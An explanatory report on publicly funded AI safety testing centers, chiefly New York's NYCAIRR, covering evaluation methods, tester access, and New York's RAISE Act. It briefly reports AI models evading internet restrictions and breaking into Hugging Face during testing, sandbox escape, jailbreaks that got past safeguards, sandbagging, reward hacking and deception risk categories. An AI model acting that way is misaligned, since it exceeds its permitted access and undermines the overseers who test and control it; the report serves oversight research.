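# State and regional AI safety centers: what models they can test and who checks the results

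## What model evaluations are and who runs them

State and regional AI safety centers are publicly funded laboratories meant to test advanced AI models independently of the companies that build them. The clearest American example is the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research (NYCAIRR), which launched at Binghamton University on 10 November 2026. The basic tool of these centers is the model evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, scored by a stated rule. Companies, national governments and private research groups already run such evaluations and disagree about whose results to trust.

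The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as drafting letters, writing software and answering questions about chemistry. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier model as one whose performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. State laws add their own thresholds. American bills often single out developers by the computing power used in training, and by cost or revenue, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

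### The parts of a test

An evaluation gives a model a task, such as finding a flaw in a web server and using it to read a protected file. Software called a harness supplies the model's tools, memory and prompts and limits its time and spending. A scoring rule defines success, for example that the answer contains the file's contents. Someone then infers something broader from the score, perhaps that the model would be of real help to a criminal with little training. Another tester can rerun the task with the same harness and scoring rule, but the inference can be wrong even if the score is right.

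The harness can greatly affect how well a model does on a test, so reporting the result from only one setup can mislead. In November 2024 the American and British governments' AI safety institutes published their first joint test, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model did worse than human experts on biological research questions, but in some instances it beat them once the testers gave it bioinformatics tools.

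Part of that exercise was a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do with good tools and prompts. The institutes tested the model on hacking problems of graded difficulty, and it solved 90% of the non-expert problems and 36% of the apprentice-level ones. A behavior evaluation tests what a model tends to do in a given situation. For example, a tester might give a model a bookkeeping job that would be much easier if it opened the payroll folder, forbid it to open that folder, and count how often it does so anyway.

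Other tests check safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as trained refusals or a filter on its output. The two institutes also used jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and obtained answers that the safeguards should have blocked.

A model that refuses every request for help with a weapon may still have the knowledge to provide it, and a tester who sees only refusals will not find this out. Some capability testers therefore use a variant of the model without the refusals. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites such tests by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit.

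### Reading a score of 30%

If a center reports that "the model completed 30% of the tasks", a reader learns only the model's success rate on those tasks, with that harness and scoring rule. Legislators would need more information to answer most of their questions about the model.

A test score is more precise when the test has more tasks. If a model completes 15 of 50 tasks, its true success rate on similar tasks could be anywhere from about 19% to 44%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it completes 150 of 500, the range narrows to about 26% to 34%.

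The average also doesn't show how successes are spread across tasks. One model might complete the same 15 of 50 tasks every time and never complete the other 35, while another completes each of the 50 about three times in ten. Both score 30%. If each model gets ten tries at every task, the first still completes only 30% of the tasks, while the second completes about 97% at least once. The two models therefore offer very different capabilities to an attacker who can retry.

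Scores also depend on how difficult the problems are. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have looked very capable or mediocre in 2024 depending on whether a headline reported the 90% or the 36%, and neither figure means much without knowing how people do on the same problems. A low score may also reflect a weak test. Testers call the effort to get a model's best performance "elicitation", and if they did little of it, a score of 30% is a lower bound on what the model can do.

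Validation means checking that a test measures what it is meant to measure, including whether its tasks represent the danger people are worried about, and that others can reproduce its result. For example, a model's score on hacking puzzles with tidy solutions may overstate or understate its ability to attack a hospital network.

Even a well-validated score applies only to the system that was tested. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that every finding should be tied to a stated "evaluation boundary", which names the version of the system, its tools, its permitted uses and anything the testers left out. They say a finding should not be extended to the developer in general or to a whole family of models, and that a new version should be reviewed again. This is strict, and expensive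 when developers update their models often, but without it a certificate could describe a version that has since been replaced.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

An audit is an outside examination of a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. It assesses the company, whereas an evaluation assesses the model. Many of those claims appear in safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is the developer's published plan for identifying severe risks and deciding what to do about them, and all nine sets of rules that CSIS compared call for one. A system card is a developer's report on the tests of a model it releases. An auditor might check whether the company ran the tests that its framework promised and whether the card reports them accurately. Some of that work is rerunning evaluations, but much of it is reading records and interviewing staff.

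Brundage and colleagues argue that testing only a company's models can lead to the wrong conclusion about the company, because risk also depends on its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, and because a model can do harm without ever going on sale. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Outside testers had usually received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a test could not have caught trouble that arose much earlier in development. Apollo does embedded evaluation, so it has a stake in the argument, but the timing of the incident supports it.

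### Who tests models now

Developers test their own models and write the system cards. Their safety frameworks also provide for outside tests, but in loose terms. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind as promising such tests "as appropriate" and OpenAI as promising them "when available and feasible".

Developers mostly bring in small specialist groups from outside. Anthropic works with METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR lives on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although it accepts free use of the companies' models. Goodfire is closer to a consultant. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four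 firms* reports that it will help debug models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish what it discovers.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has voluntary agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. The United Kingdom has its AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both bodies conducted the 2024 test under earlier names, and both belong to an international network that has published three joint exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the documented role of all ten member institutes in those exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for a 2025 exercise and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the researchers found no record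 that it ran a model itself.

Academics usually have less access to models. Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessment relies on public information and on products that anyone can use. Developers can also cut off access for university researchers who probe those products hard, or threaten them with legal action.

### The case for and against the developer's word

According to Kalkar and colleagues, companies that report on their own models largely decide what to assess, who does the testing, who pays, what to publish and how to interpret it. A company could run twenty tests and describe only the twelve that went well, and a reader of the system card might be unable to tell.

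The company also has an interest in the result, because it wants to release the model and must judge whether the model is too dangerous to release. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or to sign off early to meet a launch date. They add that close-knit teams stop voicing doubts. Even honest people can miss a risk that an outsider would ask about right away.

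Developers have the deepest access to their models and know them best. They can test a model throughout its training and talk to the engineers who made it, while an outsider may have only a login and a week to use it. When staff of METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, they could not query the model involved, and they had so many records to review that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Developers can also have legitimate reasons for leaving information out of a system card. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

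The reply is right about knowledge, but it doesn't address the conflict of interest. One recent case suggests that this conflict, or at least a habit of cautious disclosure, affects what companies report. Over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year before. METR also compared the risk report that Anthropic had published in August with a private version and other internal data. It judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted by ETV Bharat. METR hedged its own estimate heavily, and understating the pace of research is less serious than hiding a failed test, but people who read only the public report could not have discovered the understatement.

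Developers have begun to let in outside assessors. Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and much the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic says that it cannot veto their findings, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. OpenAI's program has drawn more complaints. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have narrow remits and cannot see the company's internal messages. OpenAI says that there are no standards yet for such arrangements, which it expects to deepen. Both companies choose their own assessors. A state center would avoid that objection, but it may still need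 a developer's consent to see anything beyond the public product.

### Who checks the developer, and who checks the center

"Who validates the results?" can mean who checks whether a developer's system card is accurate and whether the tests behind it were any good. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has taken on part of that job. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's six-week review of how well OpenAI's own behavior evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model earns a high score without doing the task). A state center could do similar work.

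A center's work may need checking too, because most of the complaints about developers also apply to it. A center picks its own tests and decides what to publish. It may want an alarming result before a budget vote, or a mild one to stay on good terms with the company that supplies the models. Public funding does not guarantee independence. Adan and colleagues count an evaluator as independent only if it can reach and publish its own judgments without undue influence from the developer or from whoever provides the evaluator's infrastructure. For a state center, that provider is partly the state. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that private verifiers cannot credibly certify their own staff or methods, and nothing in their reasoning exempts a public laboratory.

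METR assessed Anthropic, but the public has to take METR's judgment largely on trust. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them by saying the details would show competitors how to speed up.

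## The state and regional centers that exist

New York's center began as a university research project, and testing frontier models became its main stated purpose only later. On 21 January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul announced a Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, a campus of the State University of New York (SUNY). Donors led by Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate who co-founded Bloomberg LP, gave $30 million, and SUNY committed $25 million more. SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026) describes a center for basic technical research into the safety, security and transparency of AI. Hochul expected the center to give New Yorkers confidence in AI, "particularly in public sector applications". Secunda came closer to describing a testing laboratory, saying he hoped for research that could "test systems, measure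 performance, and explain how advanced models behave".

The university's early plans were broad. Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research* sets out four themes: safety and security, transparency, repeatable science, and keeping AI systems within ethical guidelines. It also gives examples of existing faculty work. Yu Chen develops ways to detect AI-generated content, Jeremy Blackburn studies hate speech and cyberbullying online, and Shiqi Zhang builds service robots for people with visual impairments. Zhaohan Xi's research on making large models more secure and reliable is closest to the center's later purpose, but none of the examples involves measuring whether a new model could help someone attack a power company.

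By the launch on 10 November, the emphasis had shifted to independent testing. "They'll independently test and analyze the world's most powerful AI systems," Hochul said, quoted in News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026). The center had also become a statewide network, with "New York" added to its name.

### How New York's center is organized

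NYCAIRR is based at Binghamton, but most of its scientists will work elsewhere. More than 80 researchers across the state will contribute from their own colleges and research institutions, using computers supplied by Empire AI, the state's shared computing program, according to Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director of New York's AI Safety Research* (2026).

The two interim co-directors also come from other universities. Greg Morrisett is dean of Cornell Tech, Cornell University's graduate campus in New York City, and Jeannette Wing is Columbia University's executive vice president for research. ABC Color's *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU* (2026) describes both as eminent in computer science and cybersecurity. In January, SUNY promised an immediate national search for the center's leaders, but the center launched almost ten months later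 with interim ones.

The number of contributing scientists, 80, is a poor measure of how much testing they can do. If each gave the center one day a week, they would together provide the time of 16 full-time staff. A professor with students and a laboratory to run might give less.

A network lets the state draw on specialists in biology, computer hardware and security, who rarely work in one place, without relocating them to Binghamton. But groups at different universities would have to agree on a common test harness and scoring rule before they could compare results.

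### What the center is meant to study

NYCAIRR is meant to evaluate the safety, security and operation of the most advanced models, and to develop measurements and standards that other researchers and policymakers can use. According to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, its questions include whether people can manipulate a system, whether the system can produce dangerous results, and whether it can compromise privacy. For example, a team might try to jailbreak a model or extract a private record from it.

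The research agenda goes well beyond such tests. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), a report by the local news site FingerLakes1.com, lists the fields in which the state plans to recruit nationally:

- the mathematical foundations and limits of AI
- formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written specification
- the behavior of complex systems that can act on their own
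- hardware security and privacy
- how models work inside, and how to align their behavior with intended goals
- the use of AI in scientific research and biosecurity

As an example at the launch, Morrisett asked how researchers could use formal verification to stop AI agents from escaping their sandboxes, the closed computing environments in which developers run them. The Hugging Face break-in has made this a practical problem. A proof could show that the sandbox software never opens a connection that its specification forbids, but it would not show whether the specification covers every way out or what the agent would do once outside.

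This research aims to build safer systems rather than measure the ones companies already sell. A university network may well be better at such research than at measurement, because academic careers reward new methods and few scientists will want to spend a year rerunning the same 500 tasks on every new model. But a state needs someone to do that repetitive work if it wants to know whether this month's model is more dangerous than last month's. The center also plans to pursue uses of AI in medicine and infrastructure and to train future researchers, which will leave its scientists less time for routine testing.

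Limited access may further restrict the testing. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* calls it a "potential hole" in the program that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly. The center could still test released products and open-weight models, whose parameters researchers can download and run on their own computers, but it could not test closed models before release unless the developer cooperated.

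The center also lacks a regulator's powers, although CBS News says its purpose is to "police" technology companies. The RAISE Act requires developers to register, disclose safety protocols and report serious incidents, and DIGIT implements that law. NYCAIRR will work with DIGIT at the state's request. Otherwise, its influence over developers will depend on how seriously legislators and the public take its findings.

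### What New York has published so far

By late November 2026 the center had issued announcements but no test results. Binghamton University's *Press Releases from the Center of AI Responsibility and Research* lists four items, none of them a testing protocol. Two are about the founding gift in January, one is about the governor's launch, and one is about a conference.

The conference suggests that the center is still settling its priorities. Binghamton planned it as an invitation-only meeting for 12 to 14 November, two days after the launch, where researchers would meet partners from government and industry. Binghamton University's *Fall Summit* says the meeting was intended to "lay the groundwork" for research collaboration, training and outside partnerships. On 23 November the university published a report on the event, reproduced by Targeted News Service, with a headline about experts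 helping to "sharpen focus".

The two interim appointments were the only ones made public at the launch. Columbia's student newspaper reported Wing's appointment in *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director of AI safety* (Keswani, 2026). The national recruiting drive, new measurements and standards, evidence for policymakers, and permanent building are all still promises. In the spring, the university planned to house the center temporarily on Vestal Parkway while it sought state money for the permanent building.

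Three weeks after a launch is too soon to expect a finished evaluation. The center could publish a protocol first, and outsiders would learn more from that than from another announcement. The protocol could list the first models to be tested, the harness and the scoring rules, and specify whether a developer may see or delay a finding before publication. Developers' access to findings matters because Binghamton expects the center to collaborate with industry, so the center might test a partner's model.

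### Maryland tests what its own agencies want to use

Maryland's AI incubation laboratory has a narrower role, which is to give state agencies technical help, advice and a secure place to test AI systems before deploying them. Senate Bill 597, sponsored by State Senators Benjamin Brooks and Katie Fry Hester, places the laboratory within the University System of Maryland. According to *Responsible AI, Education and Workforce Readiness*, an account of a Baltimore conference where Brooks described the law, agencies can work with university experts to evaluate new systems and assess risks to data and privacy. The law, which took effect in July, also expands AI training and creates a fellowship that brings students and recent graduates into state agencies.

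Suppose an agency wants a chatbot to answer questions about unemployment benefits. The laboratory could check whether the chatbot gives correct answers about eligibility, whether it reveals one claimant's records to another, and whether it works as well in Spanish as in English. These tests would not show whether the underlying model could help a criminal write malware.

This is less ambitious than testing the world's most powerful models, but Maryland has leverage over vendors because it is their customer. According to the same account, the law requires that a technology be secure, effective and ethical before the state spends public money on it. An agency can therefore ask a vendor for documents or a trial version and refuse to buy if the vendor declines. New York's NYCAIRR lacks this leverage because it isn't buying the models it wants to study.

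The two kinds of testing can also complement each other. If New York found that a model was easy to jailbreak, Maryland could check whether a chatbot built on that model had the same weakness.

### California plans computers, not a testing program

California's CalCompute is a plan for a public cloud computing cluster, although it is often mentioned alongside these centers. Senate Bill 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier developers, provides for a consortium within the Government Operations Agency to design it. The consortium's 14 members are to come from universities and national laboratories, labor organizations, public-interest groups and the technical field. The law favors placing the cluster within the University of California if possible.

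The consortium must report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money for it. CalCompute is meant to widen access to computing for research that benefits the public. SB 53 does not direct it to test developers' models.

The nearest equivalent in New York is therefore Empire AI. Researchers could use a cluster like this to run thousands of tests on an open-weight model, but it would help much less with a closed model, which runs on computers the developer controls. Even if California builds CalCompute in full, it may still have no center that decides which models to test or publishes the results.

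### Shanghai has published results

The clearest precedent for New York's plan is Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which opened in 2020 with the city government's backing. It is more a large research institution than a safety inspector, and it builds its own models, including the InternLM family. The national Cyberspace Administration leads enforcement of China's rules on generative AI.

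In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published a framework for managing severe risks. In a technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the laboratory then applied the framework to recent models from Chinese and American developers. The report covers seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, AI research that escapes human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

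For each risk, the researchers considered where someone might deploy the model, who or what might cause harm, and which capabilities would make the harm possible. They then used two thresholds, a "yellow line" that serves as an early warning and a "red line" that marks a risk they consider intolerable. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and suitable for routine deployment with monitoring. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Crossing the red line calls for suspending the model's development or deployment.

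No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they were effective at influencing people. Most were in the green zone for self-replication and deception, though some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, reached yellow. The researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and called for more detailed study of how an attacker might use the models.

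In that last finding, the researchers were careful not to treat an uncertain result as a safe one. The green results are harder to assess. The laboratory helped write the thresholds, ran the tests and interpreted the scores. Readers who trust every score could still disagree about where the yellow line should be. The laboratory also develops models that compete with some of those it tests, and it released the report as a preprint, which does not require outside review.

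The results are also out of date. The finding that no mid-2025 model had reached the early-warning line for cyberattacks is little help in judging the models that broke into Hugging Face a year later. The laboratory published an update, version 1.5, in February 2026. It covers five of the risks and adds more complex cyberattack scenarios and tests of agents that expand their own memory and tools. A series of reports is more useful to a government than a single one, if enough tests stay the same for readers to compare editions.

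### Beijing's institute is a research body too

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is younger. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, leads it. Beijing's authorities support the institute, but it is less clear how much the city funds or directs its work. Both the institute and the Shanghai laboratory belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that serves as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

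The Beijing institute's researchers have worked on safeguards in particular. In *PandaGuard* (2025), Shen, Zhao and colleagues tested 49 language models with 19 jailbreaking methods and 12 defenses against them. No defense was best on every measure. They also found that the results depended partly on the judge, the program or model that decides whether an answer is harmful. If one judge counts a vague description of a poison as a successful jailbreak and another does not, the same answers will produce different success rates. New York's center will face this problem when it scores tests of safeguards.

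### Was New York first?

The claim that Binghamton University's AI research center was the first of its kind has changed wording several times. In January, SUNY called it the first independent AI research center at any American public university. That is hard to defend unless "independent" has a special meaning, because the University of California, Berkeley, has had a center for research on AI safety since 2016. By the summer, Binghamton's own claim was more modest, and its *AI Responsibility and Research* calls the center "one of the nation's first" devoted to ethical AI research.

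New York appears to be the first American state to launch a center for independently testing frontier models. Maryland tests agencies' systems, and CalCompute has no duty to test anything. At the November launch, Hochul called the New York center the nation's first statewide AI research institute, while Engadget described it as the first state-run AI testing program. Engadget's description is questionable because Maryland's law had provided for a state testing laboratory four months earlier.

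Shanghai's city-backed laboratory published its results about 16 months before NYCAIRR launched, so New York was not the first place outside a national government to do this work. New York's claim is about founding a center, since it has not yet published a test.

| Body | Mandate | What it tests | Access to models | Legal standing | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYCAIRR, New York | Safety research, independent testing and evidence for policy | Frontier models (planned) | Public products and open-weight models, unless developers offer more | University-based research network; works with DIGIT at the state's request | None by late November 2026 |
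| AI incubation laboratory, Maryland | Help for state agencies before they deploy AI | Systems that agencies plan to use | Through the agency that wants the system | Created by Senate Bill 597 within the state university system | None reported at the October conference |
| CalCompute, California | Public computing for research | Nothing; it has no testing mandate | None of its own | Planned under SB 53, subject to funding | Not applicable; planning report due 1 January 2027 if funded |
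| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Broad AI research, including building models | Chinese and American frontier models | Open-weight models and available products | City-backed research institution, not a regulator | Risk reports in July 2025 and February 2026 |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Research on AI safety and governance | Language models and their safeguards | Open-weight models and available products | Research institute with city support, not a regulator | Research papers, including a 49-model jailbreaking study |

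## What models and records a state center can obtain

A state center can test any AI model that the public can use, but it needs the developer's permission for almost anything more. Testers' access level, meaning how much they can reach, ranges from the product on sale to the company's internal records and limits what a test can establish. A center that first sees a model on release day also cannot influence the decision to release it.

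*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) separates three things a developer can grant a tester: access to the model, information about it, and time. It describes three access levels. At AL1, the tester can send prompts, read the answers and learn a few facts about the model. AL2 adds a partial view of the model's inner workings and substantial information about it. AL3 gives full access to the internals, including the ability to train the model further, and comprehensive information. The paper suggests that AL1 might be enough for a minor update, while a model far more capable than its predecessors might call for AL3.

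That scheme assumes a developer willing to cooperate. A state center also has to know what it can get from one that isn't.

### The public product and the programming interface

Anyone with an account can question a released model through a chat product. Many developers also sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a tester's software send prompts automatically and connect the model to the tester's own harness. Either way, a center can study what the public encounters, including whether the model gives dangerous instructions and whether known jailbreaks work.

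These tests can reveal a danger but are poor at ruling one out. Charnock and colleagues point out that a product's safeguards can hide what the model can do. Limits on use may also stop a tester from collecting enough results to be statistically meaningful. If a center wants to try 500 tasks ten times each and its account allows 100 runs a day, the test would take 50 days. The developer might replace the model before the test ended, and other laboratories could then not repeat it on the same version.

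### Downloadable weights

The developer of an open-weight model cannot limit how many times a center runs it or withdraw the version under test. The center can train the model to stop refusing requests and see what it then does. It can also record the model's activations, the numbers computed inside it as it runs, which help testers find weaknesses that testing with prompts alone would miss. Another laboratory can download the same weights and check the result.

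Downloading an open-weight model gives a state the deepest access it can get without negotiating with anyone. However, a center cannot learn from the weights alone what data the developer used or what the developer found in its own tests. Testing an open-weight model also reveals little about a closed competitor. Criminals can download the same weights, and if the center found a danger, it could warn hospitals or state agencies, but the developer could not recall the copies.

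### Special access for researchers

The developer of a closed model decides whether a tester gets more access than the public does. It might share the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before answering, which could help the tester understand why the model failed a task. If a model fails a chemistry task, for example, its chain of thought might suggest that it lacked the knowledge for a step, or that it recognized the task as dangerous and deliberately gave a vague answer.

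A developer can also supply a version of the model that does not refuse requests, or let the tester train the model a little further to see whether this brings out a hidden ability. Some testers get log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Using these reduces the random variation in a score, so a tester can learn more from the same number of runs.

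Developers have good reasons to be careful with this access. According to Charnock and colleagues, a tester could use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and design, and a malicious tester could use a model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. They think companies can manage most of the risk with temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and APIs that offer these tools without handing over the weights. That is plausible, but company staff would have to set up and supervise each arrangement, and a new state center may not be their first priority.

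### Models before release

A tester with access before release can influence the developer's decision, but often has very little time. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other outside assessments have lasted more than 20 working days. A week may be enough to run a prepared test, but it is hardly enough to design a new one or find out why a score looks odd. The developer may also change the model after the test, so the center needs to know whether the version it examined is the one that was released.

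Companies use some models only internally, for programming and research, and never sell them. Testing public products would not cover these models.

### Internal records

A company's records can include test results it did not publish, details of its training and safeguards, and logs of incidents. A state center can use them to learn things it could not learn by testing the model, such as whether a system card left out a failed test. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report with a private version and found that the public one understated the pace of the company's research.

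Unlike tests of a product, a company's records show what it did and concluded. But those records can look orderly even when the test was badly designed, so an outsider would usually need to rerun the test to find out whether a low score reflects the model or a flaw in the test.

| Access level | What a tester can find out | What stays closed | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product or API | How the released system behaves, and whether known jailbreaks work | Capabilities hidden by safeguards; unreleased models | Nobody's beyond the terms of service |
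| Downloadable weights | What the model can do without refusals or after more training; whether others get the same result | Training data and the developer's own tests; closed models | Nobody's beyond the model's license |
| Special researcher access | Why a closed model failed or refused; what it can do with reduced safeguards | Company decisions and unpublished results | The developer's |
| Models before release | Whether a danger exists while the developer can still delay the release | Later changes to the model; systems the company keeps for itself | The developer's |
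| Internal records | Whether public reports are complete and the company kept its promises | Whether the tests were any good, unless the tester can rerun them | The developer's, unless a law compels disclosure |

### How far Engadget's criticism holds

New York's program, NYCAIRR, can test a released model for behavior its developer has not disclosed. For example, it can prompt a chatbot for bomb recipes to see how easily the chatbot gives them out. Engadget's objection that the program can study only what companies disclose is therefore overstated for released models.

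The criticism is right about unreleased closed models and systems that companies use only internally. Engadget adds that the RAISE Act will make companies disclose more but will not solve the problem of unreleased models. The text of the act largely supports this, although it provides for some records that the public will never see.

### What the RAISE Act requires

Governor Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had proposed replacing its text with a weaker California law's, and legislators won back some stricter measures, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul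 signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amended text in New York State Senate's *S. 8828* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later training by the developer. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would take nearly four months to do that many. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The act covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, wherever the company has its headquarters.

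| Record | Who must produce it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement (registration) | Large frontier developers | Before developing or operating a frontier model in New York; again every two years or after a material change | DIGIT, which publishes a list of those that have filed |
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Annual review; material changes published within 30 days | Everyone |
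| Basic transparency report | All frontier developers | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | Everyone |
| Summaries of risk assessments and results, within that report | Large frontier developers | By the same release | Everyone |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, unless DIGIT agrees to another schedule | Authorized DIGIT staff and government bodies that DIGIT chooses |
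| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours | DIGIT and government bodies that it chooses |

The state will learn from registration whom to contact, but little about which models to test. The disclosure statement must give the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but the act does not require a list of the developer's models. DIGIT could ask for more, because it decides what information the statement must contain.

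The safety framework must describe how the developer sets danger thresholds, tests for them, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. A system card can serve as the transparency report. A developer may publish that report on the day it releases the model, so a center cannot count on seeing it earlier.

These duties center on catastrophic risk, which the act defines narrowly. A single incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. A center interested in whether chatbots mislead people about benefits or leak their medical details will find little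 in these filings, but it can test for many such harms with the public product.

Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The act has no provision allowing DIGIT or a research center to ask to read that text.

### No right to test a model

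The act gives neither DIGIT nor NYCAIRR a right to test models. DIGIT can receive filings, review incident reports, write rules and penalize companies that fail to register. The act comes closest to compulsory outside testing by requiring a large developer's framework to describe its use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The developer chooses those third parties and must summarize how far they were involved with each new model, but accurately reporting very little involvement would seem to satisfy that duty.

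The act removes two possible obstacles to voluntary testing. Sharing a model mainly for evaluation does not count as "deploying" it, so a company could share an unreleased model with NYCAIRR without first publishing a transparency report. The act also exempts the Empire AI consortium and accredited New York colleges and universities engaged in academic research on AI. Without this exemption, if NYCAIRR retrained a very large open-weight model, the university might become a frontier developer because the original developer's computing could count toward the threshold.

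DIGIT could also use its power to make rules. The act lets it consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency, such as requirements to provide information about the aftermath of incidents. A rule requiring developers to report how many times they ran each test, and with what harness, would fit this language fairly well, but a rule requiring them to hand over the model would be much harder to defend because the clause is about information.

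DIGIT is very new. Hochul proposed it in January 2026, and her announcement gave no details of its authority (National Law Review, *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda*, 2026). Its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, came from an AI security company in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). An office this small would have good reason to rely on NYCAIRR's scientists.

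### What DIGIT may pass to the center

NYCAIRR will help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, according to the payments news site The Paypers. The center needs no special permission for this because the frameworks are public. The confidential filings are more useful to a tester, but it is less clear whether the center has a right to see them.

DIGIT may, at its discretion, send incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks to "other governmental entities", a phrase the act does not define. Binghamton University might qualify because it belongs to the state university system, but Cornell Tech, where interim co-director Greg Morrisett is dean, is part of a private university. DIGIT must also restrict the internal-use reports to people authorized to know the information. It could perhaps authorize named scientists as advisers, but it would be safer for the legislature to settle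 the question, or for DIGIT to do so by rule, before anyone shares the reports.

Even then, the center would receive only summaries. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, internal-use filings are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter under current state guidance. The summary for January to March 2027 would therefore arrive by 30 April, when a model the company began using in January might already have a successor.

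Confidentiality would also limit what the center could publish. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from New York's open-records law. NYCAIRR might use a confidential summary to choose its next test, then publish the results of that test. But readers could not check a conclusion based on the summary itself. DIGIT's annual reports, which begin in 2028, must anonymize and aggregate incidents.

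### What a bad finding can trigger

Under the RAISE Act, the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to file or publish a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or compliance, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own safety framework. The center's finding that a model is dangerous would support a suit only if it helped prove one of these violations.

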